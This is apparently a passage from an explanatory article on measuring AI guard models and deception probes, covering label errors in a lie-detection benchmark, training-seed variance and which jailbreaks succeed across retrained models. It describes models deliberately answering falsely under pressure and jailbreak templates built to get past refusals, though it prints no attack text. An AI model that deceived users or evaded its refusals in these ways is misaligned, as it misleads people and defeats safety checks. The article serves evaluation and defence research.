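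The threshold also has to suit the material the monitor will see. In one of the paper's experiments, thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data.

### Errors in the labels

A team that rewrites a probe from scratch usually still tests it with the original labels, including any that are wrong. Cooney and colleagues found signs of wrong labels in Harm Pressure, a part of the lie-detection benchmark Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025). Harm Pressure takes its questions from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

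To produce the labels, the benchmark's developers first ask a model each question in several harmless ways. If the model consistently chooses the answer in the WMDP key, they take this as evidence that it knows the answer. They then ask again, adding, for instance, that a correct answer will help the user build a bioweapon. If the model now chooses a different answer, they label the response a lie.

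Cooney and colleagues checked the WMDP answer key with a "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It judged that 20% of the questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, another 8% were ambiguous or had several correct answers, and 2% had no correct answer. The model can make mistakes too, but the researchers found a similar error rate when they inspected some of the questions by hand. They then had a helpful-only model check the answers marked as correct in the Harm Pressure responses from Llama 3.3 70B. It disagreed with 13% of the labels on responses marked as honest and 34% of those on responses marked as lies.

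This does not mean that 34% of the lies were really honest answers, because Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. Suppose the answer key says B, the right answer is C, and the model always chooses B in a harmless setting. If it switches to C under pressure, it has probably tried to mislead the user and told the truth by accident, so the label "lie" is still right. But if B and C are both defensible, the model may switch between them for reasons unrelated to deception. Such questions would tend to collect among the supposed lies, which may partly explain why the checker disagreed with more of those labels. Cooney and colleagues say they are uncertain how much this affects later results.

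Wrong labels could greatly affect the measured catch rate. Suppose 34 of 100 responses labeled as lies are actually honest. A perfect lie detector would flag only the other 66, for a measured catch rate of 66%. A useless detector that reacted to any mention of bioweapons could flag all 100 and appear perfect. If the researchers measured false alarms only on everyday instructions, which rarely mention bioweapons, they would not notice the problem.

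A flawed source does not always produce flawed labels. Wang and colleagues had built their own version of the same test from WMDP questions to study another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. When Cooney and colleagues checked those labels, the checker flagged only one as plainly wrong, and the researchers judged that label correct. The checker marked 15 more questions as possibly ambiguous.

Correcting the answer key would not settle the harder question of whether a wrong answer under pressure is deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a Harm Pressure question. Its responses often gave a wrong letter, followed immediately by an explanation that the wrong choice was meant to disrupt the user's plan. The benchmark's rule would label such a response a lie despite this explanation to the user.

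They have similar doubts about role-playing tests, including some that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used. A model that plays a dishonest character may be following an instruction to write fiction, and may no more intend to mislead anyone than an actor does. Chughtai co-wrote both papers. The later paper predates the calibration finding, so it isn't a reply to it, but it raises a separate question about the 73.2%: how many of the responses in the role-playing set are examples of the deception the probe is meant to find?

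Rewriting the probe's code again, or testing it on new WMDP questions labeled from the same key, can't show whether the labels are correct. Someone has to relabel the responses, and for the role-playing set they first have to decide what counts as deception.

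## How far do scores move when only the training seed changes?

How much a guard model's score changes after retraining with a new seed depends partly on the kind of model. In experiments on image classifiers, scores usually move by a few points at most, and much of that movement comes from the limited size of the test set. Fine-tuned language models, which include many guard models, can vary a good deal more.

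### What the seed controls

*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) lists four common kinds of random choice in training a neural network. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start at random values. The program shuffles the training examples and presents them in small batches. Many networks use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers may also use augmentation, which alters the training examples at random, for instance by flipping a photograph.

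All four depend on random number generators, so a fixed seed makes them the same in every run, but the runs can still differ, even on a single machine. Several processes may prepare the data in parallel and finish in a different order each time. The software may time several ways of doing the same calculation and pick whichever is fastest in that run. A graphics processor may also add numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding.

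These tiny differences can grow during training. Pham and colleagues trained a large image classifier 16 times on the same hardware with every seed fixed, and its accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. When the seeds were not fixed, the largest range for that classifier was about the same, at 2.8 points. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports that the standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of a run from the average) across 50 trainings with one fixed seed was 74% as large as across 50 trainings with different seeds. Software has changed since 2020, but a team that sets the published seed and gets a slightly different score still shouldn't conclude that someone altered the code.

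Some classifiers hardly depend on the seed. Logistic regression and similar linear methods, with the usual settings, have a single best solution, and training reaches it from any starting point. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, retrained a linear image classifier many times and found that its accuracy varied by less than 0.01%. The deception probe that Cooney and colleagues re-implemented used logistic regression, so ten retrainings would probably give nearly identical scores, all with the same faulty threshold.

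### A score as a random variable

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) treats a published score as a random draw from the scores that the same method could have produced. It attributes the randomness to three sources. The first is the data, because the examples are a sample from a larger population and the split is one of many possible splits. The second is the random choices made during training, described above. The third is the search for hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training, such as how large a step the program takes when it adjusts the weights. Developers usually try many values and keep the ones that do best on validation data, so another search could end with different settings.

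The researchers compared these sources on five tasks: two involving images, two involving sentences, and one predicting whether protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of chance in the data and in training, they trained 200 times, varying that source and holding the others fixed. They also ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches with each of three search methods. The experiments used about eight years of GPU time.

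Resampling the data moved the scores most. The team used a bootstrap, which draws a training set at random from the available examples, allowing repeats, and tests on the examples left out. Changing either the initial weights or the order of the data generally produced less than half as much variance (the square of the standard deviation). The hyperparameter searches added about as much variance as the initial weights, but researchers who repeat training often vary only the initial weights.

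The data matter so much mainly because test sets are small. If a classifier has accuracy p on the population, its score on n random test examples has a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/n). One of the sentence tasks had 277 test examples and an accuracy of about 66%, which gives a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. One of the image tasks had 10,000 examples and an accuracy of about 91%, which gives 0.3 points. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the spread they observed when resampling was close to what this formula predicts. Public sets of harmful prompts typically have 100 to 500 items, so they are closer in size to the sentence task.

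A team that changes only the seed therefore leaves the largest source of chance untouched. Extra runs also help less than one might expect, because runs that share a test set share its peculiarities. If each score has variance V and any two scores have correlation ρ, the average of k scores has variance

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV.

The first term shrinks as the team adds runs, but the second approaches ρV. With a correlation of 0.5, five runs reduce the variance to 0.6V, and a million runs would only reduce it to about 0.5V.

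Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible at once, because this makes the scores from individual runs less correlated and their average more accurate. They suggest giving each run a new split as well as a new seed and, if there is enough computing time, a new hyperparameter search. When they varied only the initial weights, the average of 100 runs was no more accurate than the average of about two fully independent runs, even in the task where this approach worked best. When they varied everything except the hyperparameter search, 100 runs were equivalent to between two and 100 independent ones, depending on the task. This took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for repeating the search in every run.

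The advice to vary everything together suits a team that wants to know how well a method works on average. It is less useful to an auditor who wants to know whether one published score depended on a lucky seed, because it won't show which source of variation moved the score. It also requires access to the training process. Bouthillier and colleagues say that their analysis does not apply to a model bought through an online service, where only the test data can be varied.

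### What retraining adds to the 91%

The hypothetical guard model caught 910 of 1,000 harmful prompts. If the second team retrains it five times with new seeds, and the catch rates on those prompts average 91% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the standard error of the average is 0.6/√5, or 0.27 points. For a 95% interval, the team multiplies this by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, because it estimated the standard deviation from only five runs. This gives a margin of about 0.7 points either way.

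That margin covers only random variation in training. Testing on a sample of 1,000 prompts leaves a separate margin of about 1.8 points around any one guard's score. Training with more seeds can't remove this error, because every retrained guard is tested on the same prompts. The team would need about 6,400 prompts to reduce the margin to 0.7 points.

Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores are normally distributed, a measured standard deviation of 0.6 points is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 1.7.

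Retraining more times makes the average score more precise, but it also gives a developer more chances to pick a flattering result. The figures below assume that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

| Retrainings | Margin around the average, from seeds alone | Expected lead of the best run over the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 20 | 0.3 points | 1.1 points |
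| 100 | 0.1 points | 1.5 points |

The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.1 percentage points when the standard deviation is 0.6. A developer who trains 20 guards and publishes the best test score will therefore report about 92.1% for a method that averages 91%. A rival who trains an equally good method only once will appear about a point behind.

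### Searching for a lucky seed

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier with 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes. The average accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed reached 89.01% and the best 90.83%, a gap of 1.82 points, which he says computer-vision researchers would widely consider significant.

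The gap is roughly what we should expect from such a large search, since ten thousand draws from a bell curve with that standard deviation would typically span about 1.8 points. Most seeds gave scores between 89.5% and 90.5%. Picard also took three larger networks that were already trained, gave each a new final layer, and fine-tuned each with 50 seeds on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Their standard deviations were about 0.1 points, and the best and worst runs were about half a point apart.

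Picard argues that researchers may select lucky seeds without meaning to, even though few would deliberately try 10,000. A developer who changes a setting and retrains also gets new random choices. If the score rises, the developer keeps the change, even when the rise was luck. Similar selection can happen across a field, because the major computer-vision conferences receive over 10,000 submissions a year and reviewers tend to favour higher scores. Picard suspects that many published results are overstated for this reason, though his experiments don't measure how many. He asks authors to report the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over several seeds.

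### Is a lucky seed a better classifier?

Picard noticed that the spread did not narrow with longer training and concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan tested that idea in a paper first circulated as *Calibrated Chaos* and found it mostly wrong for a similar classifier on the same photographs.

Jordan trained the classifier 60,000 times and divided the 10,000 test photographs into two halves. If some seeds produce better classifiers, the ones that do well on the first half should also do well on the second. After full training, they hardly did. The best classifier on the first half was only average on the second, and the top quarter were only 0.02 percentage points above average. Jordan estimated that accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points on the test set but only 0.033 points on the whole population of photographs it represents. Nearly all the classifiers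 were equally good, but each made its mistakes on a somewhat different set of photographs.

He also derived a formula for the spread that this produces. It relies on an earlier finding about groups of retrained networks: if 70% of them assign an item to a class, the chance that it belongs to that class is about 70%. Applied to a guard model, take the prompts that 70% of retrained guards would call harmful. A randomly chosen guard is wrong about such a prompt with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, because either the guard calls it harmful and it is safe, or the reverse. The variance of the guard's verdict on one such prompt is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, exactly half the error rate. The same holds for any other percentage. If the guards also err independently on different prompts, the score on n test prompts has a variance of about

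error rate / 2n.

The formula closely matched the spread in 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10. For an error rate of 9% on 1,000 prompts, it gives a standard deviation of 0.67 points. This is only a rough guide for the hypothetical guard, because the formula is for accuracy on both classes and the 91% was measured only on harmful prompts. Still, the second team measured 0.6 points, which is about what the team should expect if the seed made no real difference to the guard's quality.

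In that case, averaging over many seeds would slightly reduce the error from the choice of prompts, because it would even out the randomness in each guard's verdicts. The 1.8-point margin would fall to about 1.3 points but no lower. The 1.1-point lead from choosing the best of 20 seeds by test score would disappear entirely on new prompts.

Picard's warning about published scores still holds. A lucky seed can make a method look better than its rival, and if the luck applies only to one test set, the apparent improvement is even less useful to a user.

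Jordan found two important exceptions, the first of which was unstable training. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model from Google, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but he estimated that real differences in quality had a standard deviation of only 0.21 points. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so some of its seeds really were much better than others. The second exception was test data from a different source than the training data. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, the real variance between seeds was at least six times as large on three sets of unfamiliar images as on the ordinary test images.

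Either exception could apply to a guard model, since many guards are fine-tuned language models and users' prompts may look quite different from the training prompts. With enough retrained guards (more than five), a team can check for real differences without further training by randomly splitting its 1,000 prompts in half and seeing whether the same seeds do well on both halves. It could also compare the spread with the formula. If the standard deviation over many seeds were 2 points instead of 0.6, chance on individual prompts would account for only about 0.67 points, leaving real differences with a standard deviation of √(2² − 0.67²), or about 1.9 points.

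Choosing a seed on validation data, as Kramár and colleagues did, can be good practice when the differences between seeds are real. Whether this gave them a better probe depends on how much their 100 candidates really differed. For the smaller BERT model, the top 15% of seeds on validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data.

### How many runs are enough?

Software engineers dealt with a similar problem before deep learning became common, because they often use algorithms that make random choices, for example to generate tests for a program. *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) gives the example of a tool that finds its first bug after 24 tests in one run, 2 in the next and 274 in a third. The average is 100, which is far from all three results.

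Arcuri and Briand reviewed papers published in 2009 in a leading journal and two conferences, and found 16 that used randomised algorithms. Half of these relied on a single run for at least some of their results, and only five used any statistical test. Arcuri and Briand recommend at least 1,000 runs for each problem, and say that researchers who do fewer should explain why and report how long the whole experiment took. They see little excuse for stopping at 30 runs if those runs took an hour.

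Retraining a large guard model a thousand times would take far too much compute, but the requirement to justify a smaller number still makes sense. Probes need little enough compute that many runs are practical, and Kramár and colleagues used 100 seeds for each probe. Fine-tuning a language model takes more compute, and a team might have good reason to stop at five runs.

Machine-learning researchers have often relied on a single training run. Pham and colleagues found 225 recent papers from leading conferences that trained and tested deep-learning systems, and estimated that only 19.5% used repeated runs to measure variation. They also surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners, of whom 83.8% were unaware or unsure that scores can vary even when every seed is fixed.

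In one of their comparisons, a larger image classifier averaged 91.2% and a smaller one 90.3%, over 16 runs each. But the larger one's worst run scored 90.4%, below the smaller one's best run of 91.4%. A researcher who trained each of them once could, with bad luck, have reported that the smaller one was more accurate.

In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, researchers who compared single runs declared a winner about 10% of the time when there was no real difference, and missed about 75% of the improvements large enough to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues propose training both methods on many of the same random splits, and treating an improvement as worth reporting if the first method wins at least 75% of the time and chance can't explain the result. With 50 splits, this rule gave about 5% false alarms and missed about 30% of the meaningful improvements. Arcuri and Briand recommend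 a similar measure, the probability that a run of one algorithm gives a higher result than a run of the other. It doesn't require the results to follow a bell curve.

Scores from different seeds often don't follow a normal distribution. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reports 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, on models that classify images or forecast time series. Many of the score distributions were lopsided or had extreme outliers. The forecasting models produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as the image classifiers. Among the image classifiers, a good average score did not predict how consistent the runs were.

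Coakley and Gundersen say most studies use between three and ten seeds, which is too few to reveal rare failures. If one seed in 50 produces a poor classifier, five runs will miss the problem 90% of the time, and even 100 runs will miss it 13% of the time. A few runs can miss common failures too. In one set of 16 runs by Pham and colleagues, 12 classifiers learned to recognise handwritten digits and four almost completely failed, with accuracies below 20%. At that failure rate, three runs would include no failures 42% of the time.

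A developer who tests each guard before releasing it should catch a complete failure. The rare bad seed is a greater risk when a company retrains its guard regularly and assumes the original test still applies. Neither study included guard models, so we can't use either to estimate how common bad seeds are among guards.

### Seeds in safety evaluations

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how seeds affect a safety score in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a language model, even on harmless examples, can make it more likely to answer harmful requests. The team fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. They gave each copy 440 unsafe requests from the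 SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge counted how many it fulfilled.

Every combination of model and data produced a model substantially more harmful than the original with every seed, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. The training seed may not have caused all of this difference, because the figures appear to come from tests in which the model's responses were also partly random.

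If each answer varied independently by chance, the standard deviation on 440 requests would be at most about 2 points, and five runs would typically span less than 5 points. The 9-point gap is about twice that, but it is the widest the team found among many combinations, so it overstates the usual effect of a seed. A gap this large could still mislead a researcher who trained once without a safety fix and once with it. If the scores were 82% without the fix and 73% with it, the researcher might credit the fix with an improvement that came from the seeds.

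Scores for individual types of harm are likely to move even more. SORRY-Bench has 44 categories with ten requests each, so one changed answer moves a category's score by 10 points. Pham and colleagues saw the same problem with camels, a class with 21 test photographs. Their classifier recognised 8 of them in one run and 19 in another, although every seed was fixed and overall accuracy differed by only 2.9 points.

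Fraser and colleagues call for repeated runs despite the cost, especially in studies that claim one model is safer or one fix more effective than another. They ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models. Repeated runs of small models can be inexpensive. The team paid $37.95 to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini once on the larger of the two datasets, so five seeds would cost about $190.

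Some researchers now repeat training for their own method but not for the methods they compare it with. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way of fine-tuning language models to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker disguises them. Its main table compares this method with other safety methods, using one seed for each. In an appendix, the researchers retrain their own method with three seeds and report that its results vary little, but they give only single-seed results for the others.

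The comparison in the main table is fair in that each method gets one attempt, and Chua and colleagues say clearly which results were run with more seeds. The extra runs make it less likely that their own method's scores were a fluke, but three runs give a very poor estimate of the spread. Even if the scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the measured one. The choice of test prompts adds more uncertainty. Each attack used only 100 prompts, so each success rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 points.

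The three seeds are even less useful for deciding which method is best, because another method's single score may have been unusually good or bad. Suppose two methods both have a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds. With one run each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. Training the first method three times and averaging its scores lowers this only to 2.3 points. Training each method twice also takes four runs in total, but lowers it to 2.0 points.

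## Does a steady average mean steady behaviour on each prompt?

Two classifiers can have the same score and make different mistakes. Suppose the company retrains its hypothetical guard model with a new seed, and the old guard (A) and the new one (B) each catch 910 of the 1,000 harmful prompts. They might agree and disagree like this:

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 865 | 45 | 910 |
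| A misses | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

Guards A and B each miss 90 prompts. Each catches 45 of the prompts the other misses, so they give different answers on 90 prompts, or 9% of the test. With the same totals, they could also have missed the same 90 prompts and agreed on the whole test, or disagreed on as many as 180.

The 9% is a reasonable first guess. The finding behind Jordan's formula also implies that two retrained networks disagree about as often as each one is wrong. For example, on a prompt that 70% of guards call harmful, the chance that two guards disagree and the chance that any one guard is wrong are both 42%.

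The average stays steady because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. If each of the 90 disputed prompts is equally likely to favour A or B, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of √90, or about 9.5 prompts, which is less than one percentage point. This assumes that a guard's mistakes on different prompts are independent, which was very nearly true of Jordan's image classifiers. Of 60,000 classifiers, 36.2% recognised one difficult photograph and 60.7% recognised another. If these results were independent, 22.0% would have recognised both, and 21.8% did.

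### How often labels change

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022) trained nine programs to label computer code as vulnerable to attack or not. They trained each detector with three seeds, using the same split of a public dataset of 27,318 code samples. The F1 scores had an average standard deviation of 2.9 points, so for most detectors the team expected 95% of scores to fall within 5.8 points of the mean. Yet the predicted label changed between seeds for an average of 34.9% of the test samples.

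A detector's spread in F1 was a poor guide to how many of its labels changed. PLBART had a standard deviation of only 1.0 point, but a third of its test labels changed, compared with 28% for ReGVD, which had the largest standard deviation, 7.3 points. Even a perfect estimate of the spread would not reflect label changes whose effects on F1 cancel out.

These detectors were also weak. When the team first reproduced them on the datasets their developers had used, eight of the nine were right only 53% to 64% of the time. A classifier with low confidence on most items will change many labels when retrained. Random guessing would have changed about 75% of the labels, because three coin flips all match a quarter of the time. Samples whose labels changed had the wrong label 47% of the time, compared with 19% for the others, so instability is a useful warning that a label may be wrong.

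Toxicity classifiers, which websites use to find abusive posts, are more similar to guard models. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one 40 times, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model. The 35 versions did not all give the same label on 34.2% of the test texts.

That figure is almost identical to the 34.9% for code, but the two are not comparable, because 35 classifiers have far more chances to disagree than three. Pairwise disagreement is a better comparison. On average, two toxicity classifiers disagreed on 8.3% of the texts. When a code sample's label changes across the three seeds, two detectors agree and the third differs, so two of the three possible pairs disagree. The average pair of code detectors therefore disagreed on 34.9% × 2/3, or 23.3%, of the samples,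 nearly three times the rate for toxicity.

Gomez and colleagues compare the classifiers to judges who flip a coin in 34% of their cases. This exaggerates the randomness, because by their own figures about 30 of the 35 classifiers would agree on a typical disputed text. The classifiers disagreed more often on texts that had divided human annotators, but they sometimes disagreed even when the annotators had been unanimous, and those conflicts are hard to excuse.

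Fine-tuned classifiers often disagree less than their error rates would suggest. The published toxicity model was wrong on 17% to 42% of the texts, depending on the dataset, so its retrained versions probably shared most of their mistakes. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned an older language model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On yes-or-no reading questions, the error rate was 15% and pairs of models disagreed on only 5% of the answers. On a task that asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, the error rate was 27% and pairs disagreed on 32%. If the hypothetical guard behaved like these models, A and B would disagree on between 3% and 11% of the prompts.

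### Underspecification

Retraining can change so many labels because the training data don't determine a single classifier. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The test score can't distinguish between these classifiers, so which one the developer gets depends on an arbitrary choice such as the seed.

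To look for underspecification, they retrain a model many times, confirm that the ordinary test scores are nearly equal, and then run stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. The average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but any two classifiers disagreed on 16% of the test photographs. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 51%. (These percentages would be lower for a guard model, because with hundreds of possible labels two classifiers can both be wrong and still disagree.)

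On heavily pixelated copies of the test photographs, the standard deviation of the accuracy rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times its value on the original photographs. A classifier's accuracy on the originals hardly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated copies, so a developer who chose the seed with the best score on the originals would have gained little or nothing on the copies.

Retraining with new seeds can reveal underspecification, but it may not reveal a shortcut that every classifier learns from the data. Suppose that all the harmful prompts in a training set mention weapons and are also unusually long. One guard might learn to react to the vocabulary and another to the length. Both would do well on test prompts from the same source, but a short request about weapons might get past only the second guard. Retraining with new seeds could expose this problem, because disagreement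 between the guards would be evidence of it. But if length were by far the easiest feature to learn, every seed might produce a guard that relied on it. The guards would then agree with each other and share the same weakness, so agreement between seeds does not show that the classifiers have learned the right thing.

### The same safety training on different pretraining runs

Most seed experiments start from a language model that someone else has pretrained, meaning trained to predict text from a huge collection of documents. A second stage, post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Pretraining also involves random choices, but it costs so much that few teams can repeat it.

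In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) point out that an experiment on one pretrained model supports conclusions about that model, but not necessarily about the procedure that produced it. They released 25 versions of BERT, trained with different initial weights and data orders, so that other researchers could check whether a finding applies to the procedure or only to one model. BERT is not a chatbot and does not refuse requests, so these models could not show whether a safety result depends on the pretraining run.

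In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get a model to answer a harmful request instead of refusing it. Researchers usually test jailbreaks on one copy of a model and attribute the results to its data and safety training.

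The study used DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes, which are collections of text that differ in their sources and filtering. For each recipe, it took three models with one billion parameters (adjustable weights) that differed only in the pretraining seed. It post-trained each of these 75 models in two separate runs that differed only in the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model generated 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and a judge labelled every response as a refusal or not.

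The team measured how vulnerable a model is to a prompt by the share of its responses that were not refusals. To compare two models, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the models' shares across all the prompts. The correlation is 1 if one model's share rises in a straight line with the other's, and 0 if the shares have no linear relationship. It does not depend on each model's average share, so two models can have a high correlation even if one refuses much more often than the other.

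Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each share, and this noise would keep the correlation below 1 even for two identical models. Chang and colleagues therefore divided the measured correlation r by a term that reflects how noisy the measurements of models a and b are:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρₐ × ρ_b)

Here ρ is a model's reliability, meaning how well 20 responses per prompt would agree with another 20 from the same model. To estimate it, the team correlated the shares from the odd-numbered responses with those from the even-numbered ones. If that correlation is h, the reliability of all 20 responses is 2h/(1 + h).

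For 12 models from one data recipe, reliabilities ranged from 0.935 to 0.953. Models that shared a pretraining run had an uncorrected correlation of 0.930, which rises to 0.984 when divided by a typical reliability of 0.945. Models from different pretraining runs had an uncorrected correlation of 0.767, which rises to about 0.81 with the same correction. The gap between the two groups is nearly as large before the correction as after it, so the correction did not create the gap.

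These are the averages over all 25 recipes:

| What differs between the two models | Corrected correlation | Prompts that nearly always work on one model and also do on the other | Leads of 10 to 20 points between two attack templates that reverse on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

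("Nearly always" means at least nine times in ten.)

The squared correlation between two models' results is the share of the variation in one that a straight-line prediction from the other would explain. It is 97% for models that share a pretraining run, 66% for models that share only a recipe, and 61% for models that share neither. A new pretraining run therefore makes a large difference to which jailbreaks work, and changing the data as well adds little. The correlations ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes.

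The most effective attack also changed. Many of the prompts combine a harmful request with one of 91 templates, which are reusable wordings meant to get round a refusal. The template with the highest success rate stayed the same in 67% of pairs when only the post-training seed changed, but in only 27% when the pretraining run changed. Each template had 5 to 24 prompts, so noise must explain some of these changes. But noise affects both kinds of pair, so it can't easily explain the gap between 67% and 27%.

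A team that tests one model should therefore be cautious about naming the most dangerous template, but it can still learn a lot about which prompts are dangerous in general. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a second model from the same recipe but a different pretraining run. The prompts worked about 93% as often on the second model as on the first. The title is accurate about the differences, but most strong jailbreaks still work on both models.

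### Comparing data recipes with one model each

The data recipe affected how often a model failed more than it affected which prompts the model failed on. Chang and colleagues estimate that the recipe explains 49% of the variation in the models' average vulnerability, the pretraining run 32%, and the post-training seed 19%. These estimates are very uncertain, and the interval for the recipe runs from 12% to 70%.

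Even for averages, one model per recipe was often not enough to rank recipes correctly. For every pair of recipes, the team checked whether one model from each gave the same ranking as the six-model averages. The single models gave the opposite ranking in 23.4% of these comparisons. A coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time, so comparing single models is informative but unreliable. The true rate of wrong rankings may be a little higher, because each six-model average includes the single model compared with it.

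The reason is that the recipes were fairly similar. Their average vulnerabilities had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, barely more than the 3.44-point standard error of a single model's result. Averaging three pretraining runs per recipe would reduce the standard error to 3.44/√3, or 1.99 points.

### Repeating pretraining with the same seed

If the seed determined a model's weak points, another team could recreate them with the same seed. Chang and colleagues checked this by pretraining one of the models twice more on their own computers, with the same initial weights and data order. Each run took about four days on eight GPUs. They then gave the new models the same safety training as before.

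Models from these three same-seed runs, the original and the two repeats, had an average correlation of 0.844 with each other. For the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models with different pretraining seeds and 0.985 between models that shared a pretraining run. Using the same seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between those two figures. On harmless prompts, the correlation was slightly lower with the same seed (0.819) than with different seeds (0.851).

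The two repeats ran on the same hardware and software and still had a correlation of only 0.851, so the change of computers was not the main cause. In a separate test, two runs on the same machine already had slightly different weights after the first training step, probably because of rounding. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reported that image classifiers were similarly sensitive, and that changing a single bit in the initial weights was enough to produce the usual amount of variation between runs. Jordan reproduced this result but found that it depended on the length of training.

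An outside team therefore cannot use a published seed to recreate a large model with the same weak points. To check which prompts get past a model, the team needs the trained weights or access to the model.

### Would larger models behave the same way?

The largest models in the study had one billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. For one recipe, Chang and colleagues also tested models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. The drop was somewhat smaller at the largest size, but three sizes are too few to show a trend.

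Other work gives some reason to expect larger models to agree more. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Larger models became more alike again late in training, but smaller ones did not. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that higher-capacity medical classifiers gave fewer conflicting predictions for the same patient because they were more accurate. Neither study tested refusals, and two models could predict ordinary text almost identically but handle unusual prompts differently.

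All the models also came from the DataDecide family and had almost the same post-training. For one recipe, the team replaced the safety examples in post-training with other public data, and the drop in correlation barely changed (0.178 compared with 0.175). The result is therefore less likely to come from one set of safety examples, but this test provides little evidence about models with a different design or more thorough safety training. The judge often mistook refusals for compliance, although human labels for four of the models showed a similar gap.

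### A spread describes only the seed that varied

If Chang and colleagues had changed only the post-training seed, they would have found a correlation of 0.984. They could easily have concluded that a model's weak points follow from its data and safety training, and adding more post-training seeds would not have corrected the mistake.

The sources of randomness can also rank differently on other tasks. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT in which changing the pretraining seed caused less disagreement on language tasks than changing the fine-tuning seed. A team therefore has to vary each source to find out which one causes the most disagreement on its own task.

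The hypothetical guard's catch rate had a standard deviation of 0.6 points over five retrainings. If the company fine-tuned the same pretrained language model each time, that figure reflects only the random choices in fine-tuning. A customer can't use it to predict what will happen when the company moves to a new version of the underlying model. Similarly, the 100 seeds that Kramár and colleagues used for each probe varied only the probe, not the language model whose activations it read. A report that gives a spread over seeds should state which stage of training each seed controlled.

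### When individual prompts matter

Changes on individual prompts matter most to a team that wants to find and fix weak points. Suppose the company collects the 90 prompts that guard A missed, adds a fix, retrains, and finds that the new guard catches 45 of them. The fix may have had no effect, because guard B in the table also catches 45 of the 90 and differs from A only in its seed. B also misses 45 prompts that A caught, and the company would not notice new misses like these because it tested only the prompts that A had missed.

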